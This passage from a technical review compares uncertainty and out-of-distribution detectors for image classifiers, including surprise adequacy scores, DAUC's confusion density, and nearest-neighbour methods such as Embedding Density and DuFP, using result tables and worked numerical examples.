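Weiss and colleagues first tested the images on four classifiers: a small convolutional network, a fully connected one, a DenseNet and one built on a ResNet-50. For an image ambiguous between 3 and 8, a good classifier should pick the more likely digit only a little more than half the time, but its top two classes should be 3 and 8. The table gives averages over the four networks. "Top-two accuracy" is how often the correct label is among the two most probable classes, and "both classes found" is how often those two are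 the intended pair.

| Test images | Ambiguous images in training? | Accuracy | Top-two accuracy | Both classes found | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiGuess digits | Yes | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| AmbiGuess digits | No | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Yes | 0.72 | 0.91 | – | 0.88 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | No | 0.65 | 0.85 | – | 0.68 |
| Ordinary MNIST | No | 0.97 | 0.99 | – | 0.10 |

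The networks trained with AmbiGuess images gave the expected pattern, but they had learned from 20,000 images made and labelled by the same generator. This weakens the evidence, because they could have learned the generator's labels whether or not a person would agree with them. Networks trained only on clear digits found both intended classes for just 32% of the images.

On Ambiguous-MNIST, accuracy was higher and entropy lower, which suggests that its images are less ambiguous on average. Weiss and colleagues found that 37% of its supposedly ambiguous images were labeled with only one class, which is consistent with the low entropy threshold in the code that generated them.

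They then looked through 300 random images from each of their own test sets. They judged only a few of the digits to be bad, such as an obvious 0 containing a barely visible line, which the discriminator had apparently classified as a 1. The Fashion-MNIST images were less realistic. Most pairs of classes, such as shoes and bags, cannot be confused in real life, and most of the generated images looked like one item laid over another.

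Weiss and colleagues suggested a proper experiment with human readers as future work. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) later ran one on Ambiguous-MNIST, reported in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. About six people looked at each of 2,484 images and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit. Their majority answer differed from the original label for about 33% of the images, compared with about 3% for a sample of ordinary MNIST. A small network trained on the original labels, which came from the image generator, matched them on 88% of the images that people disagreed about, but matched the human majority on only 56%.

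Pavlovic and colleagues considered using the AmbiGuess digits too, but decided against it after inspecting them. Most looked like half of one digit's pixels combined with half of another's, which is not how people write ambiguous digits. The researchers thought Ambiguous-MNIST was closer to real handwriting, although it has the circularity that AmbiGuess avoids.

### Three surprise scores

The three detectors based on familiarity come from software testing. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argued that a good set of test inputs should range from ones that resemble the training data to ones that differ from it. They measured the difference by recording a network's neuron outputs for every training image and comparing a new image's outputs with those. If the neurons are the ones just before the final layer, their outputs form the feature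 vector z.

The three scores compare z with the training images of the predicted class ŷ, and a higher score means a more surprising image:

LSA(z) = −log p̂(z | ŷ)

MDSA(z) = D

DSA(z) = ‖z − a‖ / ‖a − b‖

LSA (likelihood-based surprise adequacy) is a kernel density estimate for the predicted class with the sign reversed, so flagging images with high LSA is the same as flagging those with low density.

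MDSA is the Mahalanobis distance D from the mean of the predicted class. Kim, Feldt and colleagues introduced it in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020), while working with Hyundai on software that labels every pixel of a road scene. LSA was too slow for this because it compares each new pixel with all the training pixels of its class. MDSA needs only the stored mean and covariance matrix, so its running time does not grow with the training set, as Weiss and Tonella point out in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022).

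DSA (distance-based surprise adequacy) divides the distance from z to a by the distance from a to b, where a is the nearest training point of the predicted class and b is the training point nearest to a from any other class. If z is one unit from a, and b is four units from a, the score is 0.25. If b is only two units from a, the score rises to 0.5. Kim, Feldt and Yoo chose this ratio because they expected images near a class boundary to be more surprising. DSA is also slow, so Weiss and colleagues searched only 30% of the training data, a shortcut taken from *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, an earlier paper by Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021).

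### The comparison

Eleven of the other 13 detectors use softmax probabilities or class predictions from one pass through the network, from repeated passes with random neurons switched off, or from an ensemble of 20 networks. Another, Dissector, checks whether the network's earlier layers support its final answer. The last is an autoencoder that scores an image by its reconstruction error, without using the classifier.

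Weiss and colleagues trained their classifiers on both ordinary and ambiguous images. They then measured how well each detector separated ordinary test images from four kinds of problem image:

- ambiguous images from AmbiGuess
- corrupted images, with damage that is not meant to change the correct label
- invalid images, meaning clothes shown to a digit classifier and digits shown to a clothes classifier
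- adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake

The table shows AUROC, averaged over the four kinds of network with five training runs each.

| Data set and detector | Ambiguous | Corrupted | Invalid | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MNIST: LSA | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| MNIST: MDSA | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
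| MNIST: DSA | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| MNIST: autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST: softmax entropy | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST: LSA | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST: MDSA | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST: DSA | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST: autoencoder | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.80 |

Softmax entropy was the best of these five at finding ambiguous images, but MDSA and DSA were much better than entropy at everything else. None of the 16 detectors scored above 0.9 on both ambiguous and invalid digits. Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers who want to catch every kind of problem need several detectors. They suggest MDSA as a fast option for corrupted and invalid images.

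The choice of density estimator made a large difference. LSA estimates density most directly of the three, but on MNIST it did slightly worse than softmax entropy, even on corrupted and invalid images. One possible reason is how the scores treat features that hardly vary within a class. MDSA divides by the variance, so a small change in such a feature raises the score a lot. LSA, as Kim, Feldt and Yoo defined it, drops the features that vary least. A corrupted digit that activates a normally inactive feature would then stand out under MDSA but not under LSA.

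The autoencoder detected clothes as invalid inputs to a digit classifier almost perfectly, but could not detect digits as invalid inputs to a clothes classifier. Weiss and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on detailed pictures of clothes also learns to reproduce simpler images, such as digits. A low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that an image resembles the training images.

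### Adversarial images

The adversarial images came from four standard attacks. MDSA detected them much better than softmax entropy did, especially on Fashion-MNIST. Kim, Feldt and Yoo had earlier reported AUROCs of up to 1.00 on MNIST and 0.945 on CIFAR-10, but they trained their detector on surprise scores from known adversarial images, which makes the task easier.

Weiss and colleagues warn against relying on these figures. The attacks changed the images only slightly, often just enough to cause an error, which leaves the classifier unsure and makes the altered image easier to detect. A stronger attack could raise the probability of the wrong class to nearly 100%, making softmax entropy useless. An attacker could also target the detector by searching for an altered image that is misclassified but has a low surprise score. Weiss and colleagues expect this to be much harder, but they did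 not try it.

### Why the ambiguous images looked typical

An AUROC of 0.17 for LSA means that in 83% of random pairs of one ambiguous and one ordinary digit, the ordinary digit had the lower density. LSA therefore carried information about ambiguity, but flagging low-density images works only if the ambiguous digits tend to have the lower density.

Flagging high-density images instead would not be a good solution. It would detect the ambiguous digits with an AUROC of 0.83, but the AUROC for corrupted digits would fall to 0.27. It would probably also fail on ambiguous images from another source.

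Weiss and colleagues attribute the low scores to the experiment's design. They put ambiguous images into the training set so that the ambiguous test images would be familiar, and a detector of unfamiliar images should ignore familiar ones. This explains why the ambiguous images did not have unusually low density, as with Dirty-MNIST. But familiarity alone would give an AUROC near 0.5. A value of 0.17 means the ambiguous images had higher density than the ordinary ones, and the researchers did not test why. The explanations that follow are inferences.

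A simple calculation suggests that the training set alone is not enough to reverse the ranking. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so if all 20,000 ambiguous ones were added, they would make up a quarter of an average class. The mean of the whole class would then lie a quarter of the way from the centre of its clear images to the centre of its ambiguous ones in latent space. Along that line, the ambiguous images would be, on average, three times as far from the mean as the clear ones, which should make them more surprising under MDSA. The real geometry is more complicated, since a 4 can be ambiguous with any of nine other digits. For the ranking to reverse, the ambiguous images probably have to be closer to the mean than the clear ones in the many other directions.

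The way AmbiGuess works makes this plausible. Each image depends only on two coordinates and on which of at most 900 autoencoders decoded it. The same autoencoders produced the training and test images, and all the images come from the area between two clusters. An ambiguous test image may therefore closely resemble several training images, whereas an ordinary test digit is a new piece of handwriting. Pavlovic and colleagues also report some overlap between the AmbiGuess training and test images, but do not say how much. Any exact copies would have a very high density.

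This could also explain the DSA result. Near a class boundary, the distance from a to b should be short, which raises the image's score. DSA nevertheless scored 0.48 on digits and 0.31 on clothes. The distance from z to a must often have shrunk by an even larger factor, as it would if the training set contained near-copies of the test image.

The reversal was stable when Weiss and colleagues retrained the networks, with a standard deviation of at most 0.02 in LSA's AUROC on ambiguous images. It is less clear whether the reversal was equally strong in all four types of network, because the appendix prints identical averages for them.

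The ranking might well be correct if the training set contained no ambiguous images. No detector was tested this way, but the first table gives some clues. Networks trained only on clear digits usually failed to find the intended pair of classes, and Weiss and colleagues describe the ambiguous images as out-of-distribution for these networks. A density flag would catch the images if they landed in an empty part of latent space, though only as unfamiliar images. It would miss them if feature collapse placed them close to the training images.

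Softmax entropy would probably do worse without ambiguous training images. Without them, its average on AmbiGuess digits fell from 1.22 to 0.73, and from 0.96 to 0.31 with the DenseNet. These averages were still well above those for ordinary digits, which were 0.10, or 0.03 with the DenseNet. The AUROC of 0.97 comes from networks trained on ambiguous images, and few real classifiers will have been trained on such images with labels this detailed.

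### Tests on harder images

Weiss and colleagues chose simple greyscale images to separate the causes of failure, and they asked others to repeat the study on harder data. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole comparison on colour photographs, but later studies cover parts of it.

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) tested detectors on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, using a VGG-16 and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Heavier corruption was easier to detect. One detector did consistently well, but it was the only one in this test that learned from examples of corrupted photographs. MDSA did not have that advantage in Weiss and colleagues' comparison. Li and colleagues tested whether their combination of ambiguity and atypicality could find misclassified inputs among clean, corrupted and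 adversarial ones. They had no separate set of ambiguous images, so their results cannot show whether density is reversed on those.

*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) has the kind of images such a test would need. It shows eight classifiers trained on ImageNet pictures that are ambiguous between animals such as a duck and a rabbit, and measures their responses using softmax outputs. Computing latent density for the same pictures would show what density ambiguous images receive when a classifier has not trained on images from the same generator.

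## Sorting flagged images by the classes around them

The surprise scores that failed on ambiguous digits mostly compare an image with training images of its predicted class. If a network classifies a half-closed digit as a 4, the digit may well have many 4s near it in latent space, but it is ambiguous because there are 9s nearby too. In *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) therefore consider both how many training images surround an image and which classes they belong to. Their method, DAUC, sorts images flagged by another uncertainty method by the likely cause. They presented an earlier version at a workshop as *DAUX* (2022).

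The two bell curves centred at −m and +m show why high density of a rival class can reveal ambiguity whether or not there is a gap between the classes. With m = 2, a low-density flag cannot separate the ambiguous midpoint from the point 4, whose class is almost certain, but the density of the − class is 0.054 at the midpoint and only 0.000000006 at the point 4. With m = 0.5, a low-density flag fails completely, but the density of the − class still works. Among points more likely to belong to the + class, it is highest next to the midpoint, whatever the value of m.

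### The confusion density matrix

DAUC begins with an ordinary kernel density estimate over the training images, and its OOD score is one over this density. For the other two scores it needs a validation set, meaning labelled images held back from training. It sorts these into cells by their true class a and predicted class b, and computes a separate density for each cell:

P(a → b) = average of K(z − zᵢ) over the validation images of class a that the classifier assigned to class b

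With ten classes, every new image gets a matrix of 100 such numbers. An ordinary confusion matrix counts each kind of mistake over the whole validation set, whereas this one measures how close a particular image is to each kind. If the classifier predicts class ĉ for the new image, the two scores are

boundary score = Σ P(c → c), summed over all classes c other than ĉ

misclassification score = Σ P(c → ĉ), summed over the same classes

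An image has a high boundary score when it lies near correctly classified images of other classes, and a high misclassification score when it lies near images that the classifier wrongly assigned to ĉ. An image can score high on both.

The boundary score depends on the width of the kernel. A classifier assigns only one class to each latent point, so correctly classified images of a rival class always lie across the decision boundary, where a very narrow kernel would never reach them. Sun and colleagues rescaled the latent features to unit variance and used a Gaussian kernel of width 1. Other kernel shapes of the same width gave similar rankings, with rank correlations above 0.86. They also kept the latent space small, and found that about ten features were enough even for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Two random images are about 4.5 units apart with ten independent features but 55 units apart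 with 1,536, and a kernel of width 1 is practically zero at that larger distance.

They chose latent space over pixel space because the network must give nearby latent points similar class probabilities, whereas a tiny adversarial change to an image's pixels can alter the prediction completely. This guarantee covers only the network's predictions, so feature collapse can still place an image of a sandal next to an image of the digit 5 in latent space.

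### Eight training images and four new ones

Suppose that the latent space has a single coordinate z, and that a classifier for 4s and 9s predicts 9 whenever z is above zero. The training set and the validation set each contain eight images, in the same places:

- 4s that the classifier gets right, at −4, −3 and −1
- 9s that the classifier gets right, at 1, 3 and 4
- 4s that the classifier mistakes for 9s, at 7 and 8

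The kernel for two images a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2), without the usual constant. The classifier predicts 9 for all four new images in the table.

| New image at | Overall density | Boundary score | Misclassification score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.226 | 0.000 | 0.001 | Clear |
| 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.109 | 0.000 | Boundary |
| 7.5 | 0.221 | 0.000 | 0.882 | Misclassification |
| 12 | 0.00004 | 0.000 | 0.000 | OOD |

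The image at 0.5 is 1.5, 3.5 and 4.5 units from the correctly classified 4s. The kernel values at those distances are 0.325, 0.002 and 0.00004, which average 0.109.

The image at 7.5 has almost the same density as the clear 9 at 3.5, so a density flag cannot distinguish them. Softmax confidence would be even higher at 7.5 because it is further from the decision boundary. Only the labels of the neighbouring images suggest that the prediction at 7.5 is wrong.

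Averaging within cells can mislead because it ignores how many images a cell contains. If the only misclassified 4 in the validation set lay at 3.5 among a thousand correctly classified 9s, a new image at 3.5 would get a misclassification score of 1, the highest possible here, even though errors at that point are rare. Accurate classifiers will often have such small cells. A classifier with 99% accuracy on 10,000 validation images makes only 100 mistakes to divide among 90 cells.

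### Where the thresholds come from

DAUC labels an image OOD if its density is lower than that of every training image. The threshold therefore depends on the lowest-density training image, which might be a scribble or a faulty scan. DDU sets its threshold at a density that 99% of the training images exceed, so one odd image affects it much less.

The OOD threshold also depends on whether a training image's own kernel counts towards its density. The definition includes it, since the average runs over the whole training set, and Sun and colleagues never mention leaving it out. This kernel has the largest possible value, because the image's distance to itself is zero, and a new image has no such term in its average. In the eight-image example, the training images at −1 and 1 have the lowest density, 0.160, which sets the threshold. The new image at 0.5 has a density of 0.157, so DAUC would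 label it OOD even though it lies between two training images. If each training image's own kernel were left out, the threshold would drop to about 0.04 and the new image would count as a boundary case.

Using only eight images exaggerates the effect, but it does not disappear in a large training set. The density at a training image always includes that image's own kernel, which contributes one. If the sparsest training image has no close neighbours, a new image can match its density only if the kernels of nearby training images add up to at least one. Two training images at a distance of 1.1 would be enough, as would ten at 2.1.

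Leaving out an image's own kernel makes the flag very cautious. A new image from the same source as N training images would lie in a sparser region than all of them only about once in N + 1 cases, or less than once in 100,000 for a training set the size of Dirty-MNIST. The flag would also miss any OOD image that was no more isolated than the most isolated training image. Duplicates complicate this further, because each ambiguous digit in the released data package, *DDU's Dirty-MNIST* by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, appears ten times with slight noise. Removing a digit's own kernel therefore still leaves the kernels of nine near-copies.

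For the boundary and misclassification scores, Sun and colleagues mainly used the 80th percentile of test-set scores as the threshold, because the classifier's validation accuracy was about 80%. A fifth of the test images therefore exceed each threshold, so even in a batch of 1,000 perfectly clear images, 200 would count as boundary cases if another method had flagged them. They report that thresholds between the 50th and 90th percentiles led to much the same conclusions about the uncertainty methods they compared. They also describe setting the misclassification threshold from the validation set, so that it doesn't depend on the test batch.

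### Two-Smiles

Two-Smiles, a demonstration dataset of points in the plane, shows the three categories in separate places. It consists of two interlocking crescents, one per class, plus a small cluster of extra points outside each crescent. Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the raw coordinates, so the latent space was the plane itself. Their test set had 3,000 familiar points and 1,500 OOD points, which lay in two places far from the training data.

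A straight line cannot separate the crescents or put the extra clusters on the correct side. DAUC labelled the distant points as OOD and the points near the line as boundary cases, and gave the clusters a high misclassification score. Like the image at 7.5, the clusters have many similar training examples and lie well away from the boundary, but the classifier misclassifies them.

Sun and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each category. For OOD images, they suggest more labelled data of that kind. For points near both the boundary and earlier mistakes, a small adjustment to the classifier may be enough. The clusters need a different latent representation. These remedies don't help with a truly ambiguous digit. DAUC has no separate category for such digits, so a clear 9 close to a badly placed boundary can end up in the same category as a digit that nobody can read.

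### Dirty-MNIST and its photographic counterpart

The main numerical test used Dirty-MNIST. Sun and colleagues counted all its generated digits as boundary cases and added 1,000 clothing pictures to the test set as OOD images. They tested the misclassification score on a separate set, half of which the classifier had misclassified. They also built Dirty-CIFAR-10, with mixtures of photographs as boundary cases and handwritten digits as OOD images. The table shows averages over repeated runs. Precision is the share of flagged images that belong to the category, recall is the share of the category that the method finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

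| Category | Dirty-MNIST: precision | Recall | F1 | Dirty-CIFAR-10: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.959 | 0.972 |
| Boundary | 0.959 | 0.963 | 0.961 | 0.813 | 0.975 | 0.887 |
| Misclassification | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.924 | 0.688 | 0.724 | 0.705 |

The perfect OOD score is weak evidence for DAUC, because clothes are easy to distinguish from digits. A shirt fills much of the picture with grey, while a digit is a thin stroke on a black background. Two off-the-shelf outlier detectors did about as well, with F1 scores of 1.0000 for an autoencoder and 0.9999 for Isolation Forest. Isolation Forest looks for points that random cuts through the data quickly separate from the rest. Still, DAUC succeeded with a small convolutional network, while DDU's density separated clothes from digits poorly with LeNet. The different density estimators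 may explain the difference in results, but the networks differed too.

On Dirty-CIFAR-10, DAUC missed about 4% of the digits on average, although they should have been even easier to spot among colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The digits had black padding to match the size of the photographs.

The boundary result looks less impressive given the makeup of the test set. Sun and colleagues state that only about 15% of it was ordinary digits. This matches the released package, in which 60,000 of the 70,000 test items are ambiguous, but not the even split that Mukhoti and colleagues describe in their paper. With this mix, labelling every digit a boundary case would give an F1 of about 0.92. The reported precision and recall also imply that DAUC labelled more than a fifth of the ordinary digits as boundary cases.

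The choice of threshold may also have helped. Precision and recall are almost equal, so DAUC must have flagged nearly as many digits as were ambiguous. The 80th percentile would have flagged far fewer and limited recall to about a quarter, so this test must have used another threshold. Someone who did not know the share of ambiguous digits in advance might choose a worse threshold, although Sun and colleagues found that precision and recall remained good over a wide range of thresholds.

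Even so, the ambiguous digits had clearly higher boundary scores than the ordinary ones, as they should. By contrast, LSA, the kernel density of the predicted class, ranked the ambiguous digits of Weiss and colleagues the wrong way round. The classifiers in both studies had trained on ambiguous images, so density estimated separately for each class can reveal ambiguity even when such images are familiar. However, the two studies used different digits. Sun and colleagues also compared only the OOD score with other detectors, so whether the boundary score finds ambiguous images that softmax entropy misses is still unknown.

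The misclassification result on Dirty-MNIST is hard to interpret because copies of the same ambiguous digit can have different labels, so the classifier gets one copy right and another wrong. No score based on the image can predict which copy it will get wrong. The F1 of 0.924 therefore probably reflects how well the score separates digits the classifier often gets wrong from digits it rarely gets wrong. On Dirty-CIFAR-10, F1 fell to 0.705. If half of that test set was misclassified too, flagging every image would have given an F1 of 0.667.

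### What ensembles and dropout flag

Sun and colleagues then used DAUC to compare three methods of measuring uncertainty, including a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout measures how much a single network's predictions vary across passes with random neurons switched off.

On Dirty-MNIST, almost all of the 5% of images the ensemble was most uncertain about were OOD. Boundary and misclassification cases came next. Monte Carlo dropout did much worse, and some of the clothing pictures were among the images with the lowest uncertainty. Sun and colleagues suggest that OOD images can produce such extreme values inside the network that switching off a few neurons doesn't change the prediction, but they did not test this directly.

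The pattern was similar on Dirty-CIFAR-10, where the ensemble again ranked more OOD images at the top and dropout did worst. A third method used a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values. It ranked fewer OOD images at the very top but had found most of them by the time it had flagged half the test set.

The OOD part of this comparison is the most reliable, because the researchers knew which images came from another source. For the other categories, they relied on DAUC's own labels. Flagged images that exceed none of DAUC's thresholds go into a group called "Other", and some of them may be good images that the uncertainty method should not have flagged.

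The categories can also guide retraining. In experiments with linear classifiers on three standard data sets, including forest cover types and spam, Sun and colleagues selected the test examples that were both boundary and misclassification cases, then trained a new classifier on only the training examples most similar to them. The new classifier's accuracy on those test examples rose as they discarded more of the other training data, until too little remained.

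### Measuring ambiguity with distances

Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, proposes a geometric score that uses no density estimate. It draws a convex hull around the training images of each class. In a plane, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The score is then

ambiguity = (distance to the nearest class hull × gap radius) / (distance to the nearest decision boundary × difference between the distances to the two closest hulls)

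where the gap radius describes the size of the gap between the hulls. The score rises close to a decision boundary, and also when two hulls are almost equally far away. If it is too high, the classifier abstains. Yousefzadeh also proves that softmax confidence must be high far from all decision boundaries, which is why confidence alone can miss unfamiliar images.

Unlike DAUC, this score combines distance from the training data and competition between classes in one number, so a high value does not show which is responsible. A hull also does not reflect how many images it contains. In the eight-image example, the two misclassified 4s stretch the hull of the 4s from −4 to 8, so that it contains every 9. The clear 9 at 3.5 then lies inside both hulls, where the formula gives zero divided by zero. This should happen less often in a large latent space, since Yousefzadeh notes that test images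 usually lie outside even the hull of the whole training set, though not far outside. The paper is marked as work in progress and has no experimental results, so there are no figures for comparing the geometric score with DAUC.

*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) also uses one part of the score, the distance to the decision boundaries, but to detect OOD images. It adjusts this distance for how far an image's features lie from the training mean, and treats a small adjusted distance as a sign that the image is OOD. An image close to a boundary may therefore be unfamiliar rather than ambiguous, and the classes of its neighbours can help show which.

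## Rejecting and ranking images by their nearest neighbours

DAUC uses an image's neighbours to explain why another method flagged it. A method can also use the neighbours to flag the image itself, if their distances or labels help predict that the classifier is wrong. Ramalho and Miranda trained a small network to make this prediction in 2019. Embedding Density, a later system, discards the classifier's answer if an image has too few close neighbours. DuFP sorts a batch of images so that people can check the most likely errors first.

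### Distance and label agreement

For each new image, Ramalho and Miranda looked up the k nearest training images in latent space and computed three statistics:

- neighbour distance: the average distance to these k images
- same-class distance: the average distance to those of the k images whose label matches the classifier's prediction
- label agreement: how many of the k images have a label that matches the prediction

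Suppose a classifier labels an image as a wolf, and the image's ten nearest neighbours are four wolves and six huskies. The label agreement is then 4, no matter how far away the neighbours are.

The table shows the AUROC of each statistic on ImageNet, with k set to 200. Three columns show how well each statistic detects misclassified images in the standard validation set, ImageNet-V2 (a newer test set for the same thousand classes) and ImageNet-C (a set of damaged photographs). The "unknown classes" column shows how well each detects photographs of things the network has no label for. NUC is the small trained network.

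| Score | Errors, validation set | Errors, ImageNet-V2 | Errors, ImageNet-C | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.848 | 0.818 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.826 | 0.816 |
| Same-class distance | 0.773 | 0.781 | 0.829 | 0.816 |
| Label agreement | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| NUC | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.862 | 0.846 |

Label agreement found errors better than either distance did, although it uses distance only to pick the neighbours. For finding errors, the classes around an image seem more informative than how densely the training images surround it. Softmax confidence, which needs no neighbour search, did better still.

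The Neighborhood Uncertainty Classifier (NUC) takes as input the feature vectors of the ten nearest neighbours, whether each neighbour's label matches the image classifier's prediction, and the softmax confidence. It outputs the probability that the prediction is wrong. Ramalho and Miranda trained NUC on the image classifier's own training images, leaving each image out of its own list of neighbours. The image classifier must still get some of these images wrong, because otherwise NUC has no errors to learn from.

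NUC beat softmax confidence by 0.014 to 0.028 in these four tests, despite being trained without any OOD images. Density may not explain the improvement, because according to the formula in the paper, NUC receives the neighbours' feature vectors but not their distances from the new image. It may therefore learn which parts of latent space contain many errors, which is roughly what DAUC's confusion density matrix records. NUC also relied substantially on softmax confidence. Without it, NUC's results depended heavily on the choice of k.

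### Dropping photographs with too few close neighbours

Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, search for neighbours in the latent space of a separate network, so their method, Embedding Density, works with any classifier. Their best results came from DINO-V2, a network that had learned from 142 million photographs without labels. They used it to compute feature vectors for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. For a new image, the system counts the training images within a distance L, and accepts the classifier's prediction only if there are enough of them. A second version of the method gives a score instead of a yes or no:

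s(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − dᵢ), summed over the N nearest neighbours

where dᵢ is the cosine distance to neighbour i, meaning one minus the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. If N is 1 and the nearest training image is at a distance of 0.2, the score is 0.8.

They tuned N on three quarters of ImageNet-V2 and tested on the remaining quarter. A harder test used 10,121 ObjectNet images, all from classes that ImageNet also has. ObjectNet shows objects from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds.

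As L gets stricter, the system keeps fewer images, and accuracy on the images it keeps should rise. Kazanskii and Kasianov plot this curve and condense it into a single number, the normalised confidence gain:

gain = (average accuracy on the kept images − accuracy on all images) / (1 − accuracy on all images)

The average covers every share of images kept, from 10% to 100%. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported gains.

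| Classifier | Test set | Accuracy on all images | Gain | Average accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | ImageNet-V2 | 70% | 0.449 | 83% |
| DeiT-Small | ImageNet-V2 | 67% | 0.431 | 81% |
| DeiT-Tiny | ImageNet-V2 | 58% | 0.408 | 75% |
| DeiT-Base | ObjectNet | 27% | 0.214 | 43% |
| DeiT-Small | ObjectNet | 23% | 0.188 | 37% |
| DeiT-Tiny | ObjectNet | 15% | 0.119 | 25% |

Embedding Density achieved roughly half of the possible gain on both ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2, so its lower gains on ObjectNet do not mean that it ranks those images much worse. A classifier that gets only 27% of ObjectNet images right leaves few correct predictions to keep, so even a perfect ranking could reach a gain of only about 0.43. On ImageNet-V2, the maximum for the same classifier is about 0.81. The ObjectNet figures are uncertain, though. When Kazanskii and Kasianov split the dataset's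 classes into three groups, DeiT-Base's gain had a standard deviation of 0.153 across them.

The choice of embedding network made a big difference. With DeiT-Base on ImageNet-V2, the gain was 0.390 for DINO-V1, an earlier version of DINO-V2 with the same number of features, and only 0.194 for MobileNet-V2, which has more features than either. Kazanskii and Kasianov credit DINO-V2's performance mainly to the size and variety of its training set. That may explain its lead over DINO-V1, but not why MobileNet-V2 did so much worse than DINO-V1, since both were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. MobileNet-V2 is a small network trained on class labels, so it may have discarded details it didn't need to tell its thousand classes apart. Combining several embedding networks did worse than using DINO-V2 alone.

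### Embedding Density against confidence and OOD scores

Kazanskii and Kasianov also compared their score with other methods on a different task, distinguishing ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet images from ImageNet ones. The energy score in the table is a standard OOD score, computed by summing the exponentials of the class scores and taking the logarithm. The softmax row comes from ODIN, an OOD method that can rescale the class scores and alter the image slightly. The best settings here did neither, so the row shows plain softmax confidence. All rows except the last use a ResNet-101 classifier.

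| Score | AUROC, ImageNet-V2 | AUROC, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.623 | 0.889 |
| Energy | 0.592 | 0.900 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.568 | 0.895 |
| Embedding Density | 0.587 | 0.851 |

None of the scores was good at detecting ImageNet-V2 photographs, which closely resemble the originals. On ObjectNet, Embedding Density was the weakest of the four. Replacing the ResNet-101 with DeiT-Tiny lowered the energy score's AUROC to 0.798 and the Mahalanobis distance's to 0.724, while Embedding Density stayed at 0.851 because it does not use the classifier. Kazanskii and Kasianov caution that the methods ran on different networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scores.

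The ImageNet-V2 results also show how different telling datasets apart is from choosing which images to reject. Density barely distinguished this test set from ImageNet, but dropping its low-density images raised accuracy considerably. The results don't show whether dropping the images with the lowest softmax confidence would have raised it even more. Ramalho and Miranda's results suggest that it might, although they measured distances in the classifier's own latent space rather than DINO-V2's.

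### The two scores in DuFP

Li and colleagues designed DuFP (Dual perspective Feature space Prioritization) for software testers who have many unlabelled images but can label only some. DuFP ranks the images from most to least likely to be misclassified. It works in the classifier's latent space and scales each feature vector to length one.

For every class y, DuFP finds the distance r_y from the new image to the k-th nearest training image of that class. It sets k to a fraction η of the class's size, where η is 0.3 divided by the square root of the size of the whole training set. For Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images in ten equal classes, this gives a k of about 7. The class-conditional density is then

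p̂(z | y) = η / (V · r_yᵈ)

Bayes' rule turns these densities into a posterior for each class, using the share of training images in the class as p(y). With ŷ as the predicted class and y* as the runner-up, the two scores are

ambiguity = p̂(y* | z) / p̂(ŷ | z)

atypicality = 1 / p̂(z | ŷ)

The prediction comes from the softmax layer and the posteriors come from the neighbours, so they can disagree. If an image is classified as a 9 but its neighbours are nearly all 4s, its ambiguity score is far above one. DuFP can therefore catch confident errors in dense regions, which a flag on overall density would miss. But the image may be a clear 4, in which case "ambiguity" is a misleading name for the problem.

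Using only the strongest rival is a simplification. Suppose one image has posteriors of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0.4 for the predicted class and 0.3 for each of two rivals. The second image is more likely to be misclassified (60% against 50%), but its ambiguity score is lower (0.75 against 1). Li and colleagues justify the simplification by assuming that modern classifiers give nearly all the probability to two classes, and they cite *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) in support. However, Heng and Soh introduce this as a condition for one of their theorems, and add that their conditions need not hold in practice.

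In their own argument, they treat rejection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the prediction is right or that it is wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is the density of correctly classified images at z divided by the density of misclassified ones. No other score lets fewer errors through while rejecting the same share of correct predictions. If the classifier's top probability is accurate and only two classes matter, the gap between the top two class scores ranks images in the same order as this ratio.

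### What a 1% larger radius does

The exponent d, which makes absolute densities almost meaningless in a large latent space, also distorts comparisons between classes. A 1% larger r shrinks the estimated density by a factor of 1.01ᵈ:

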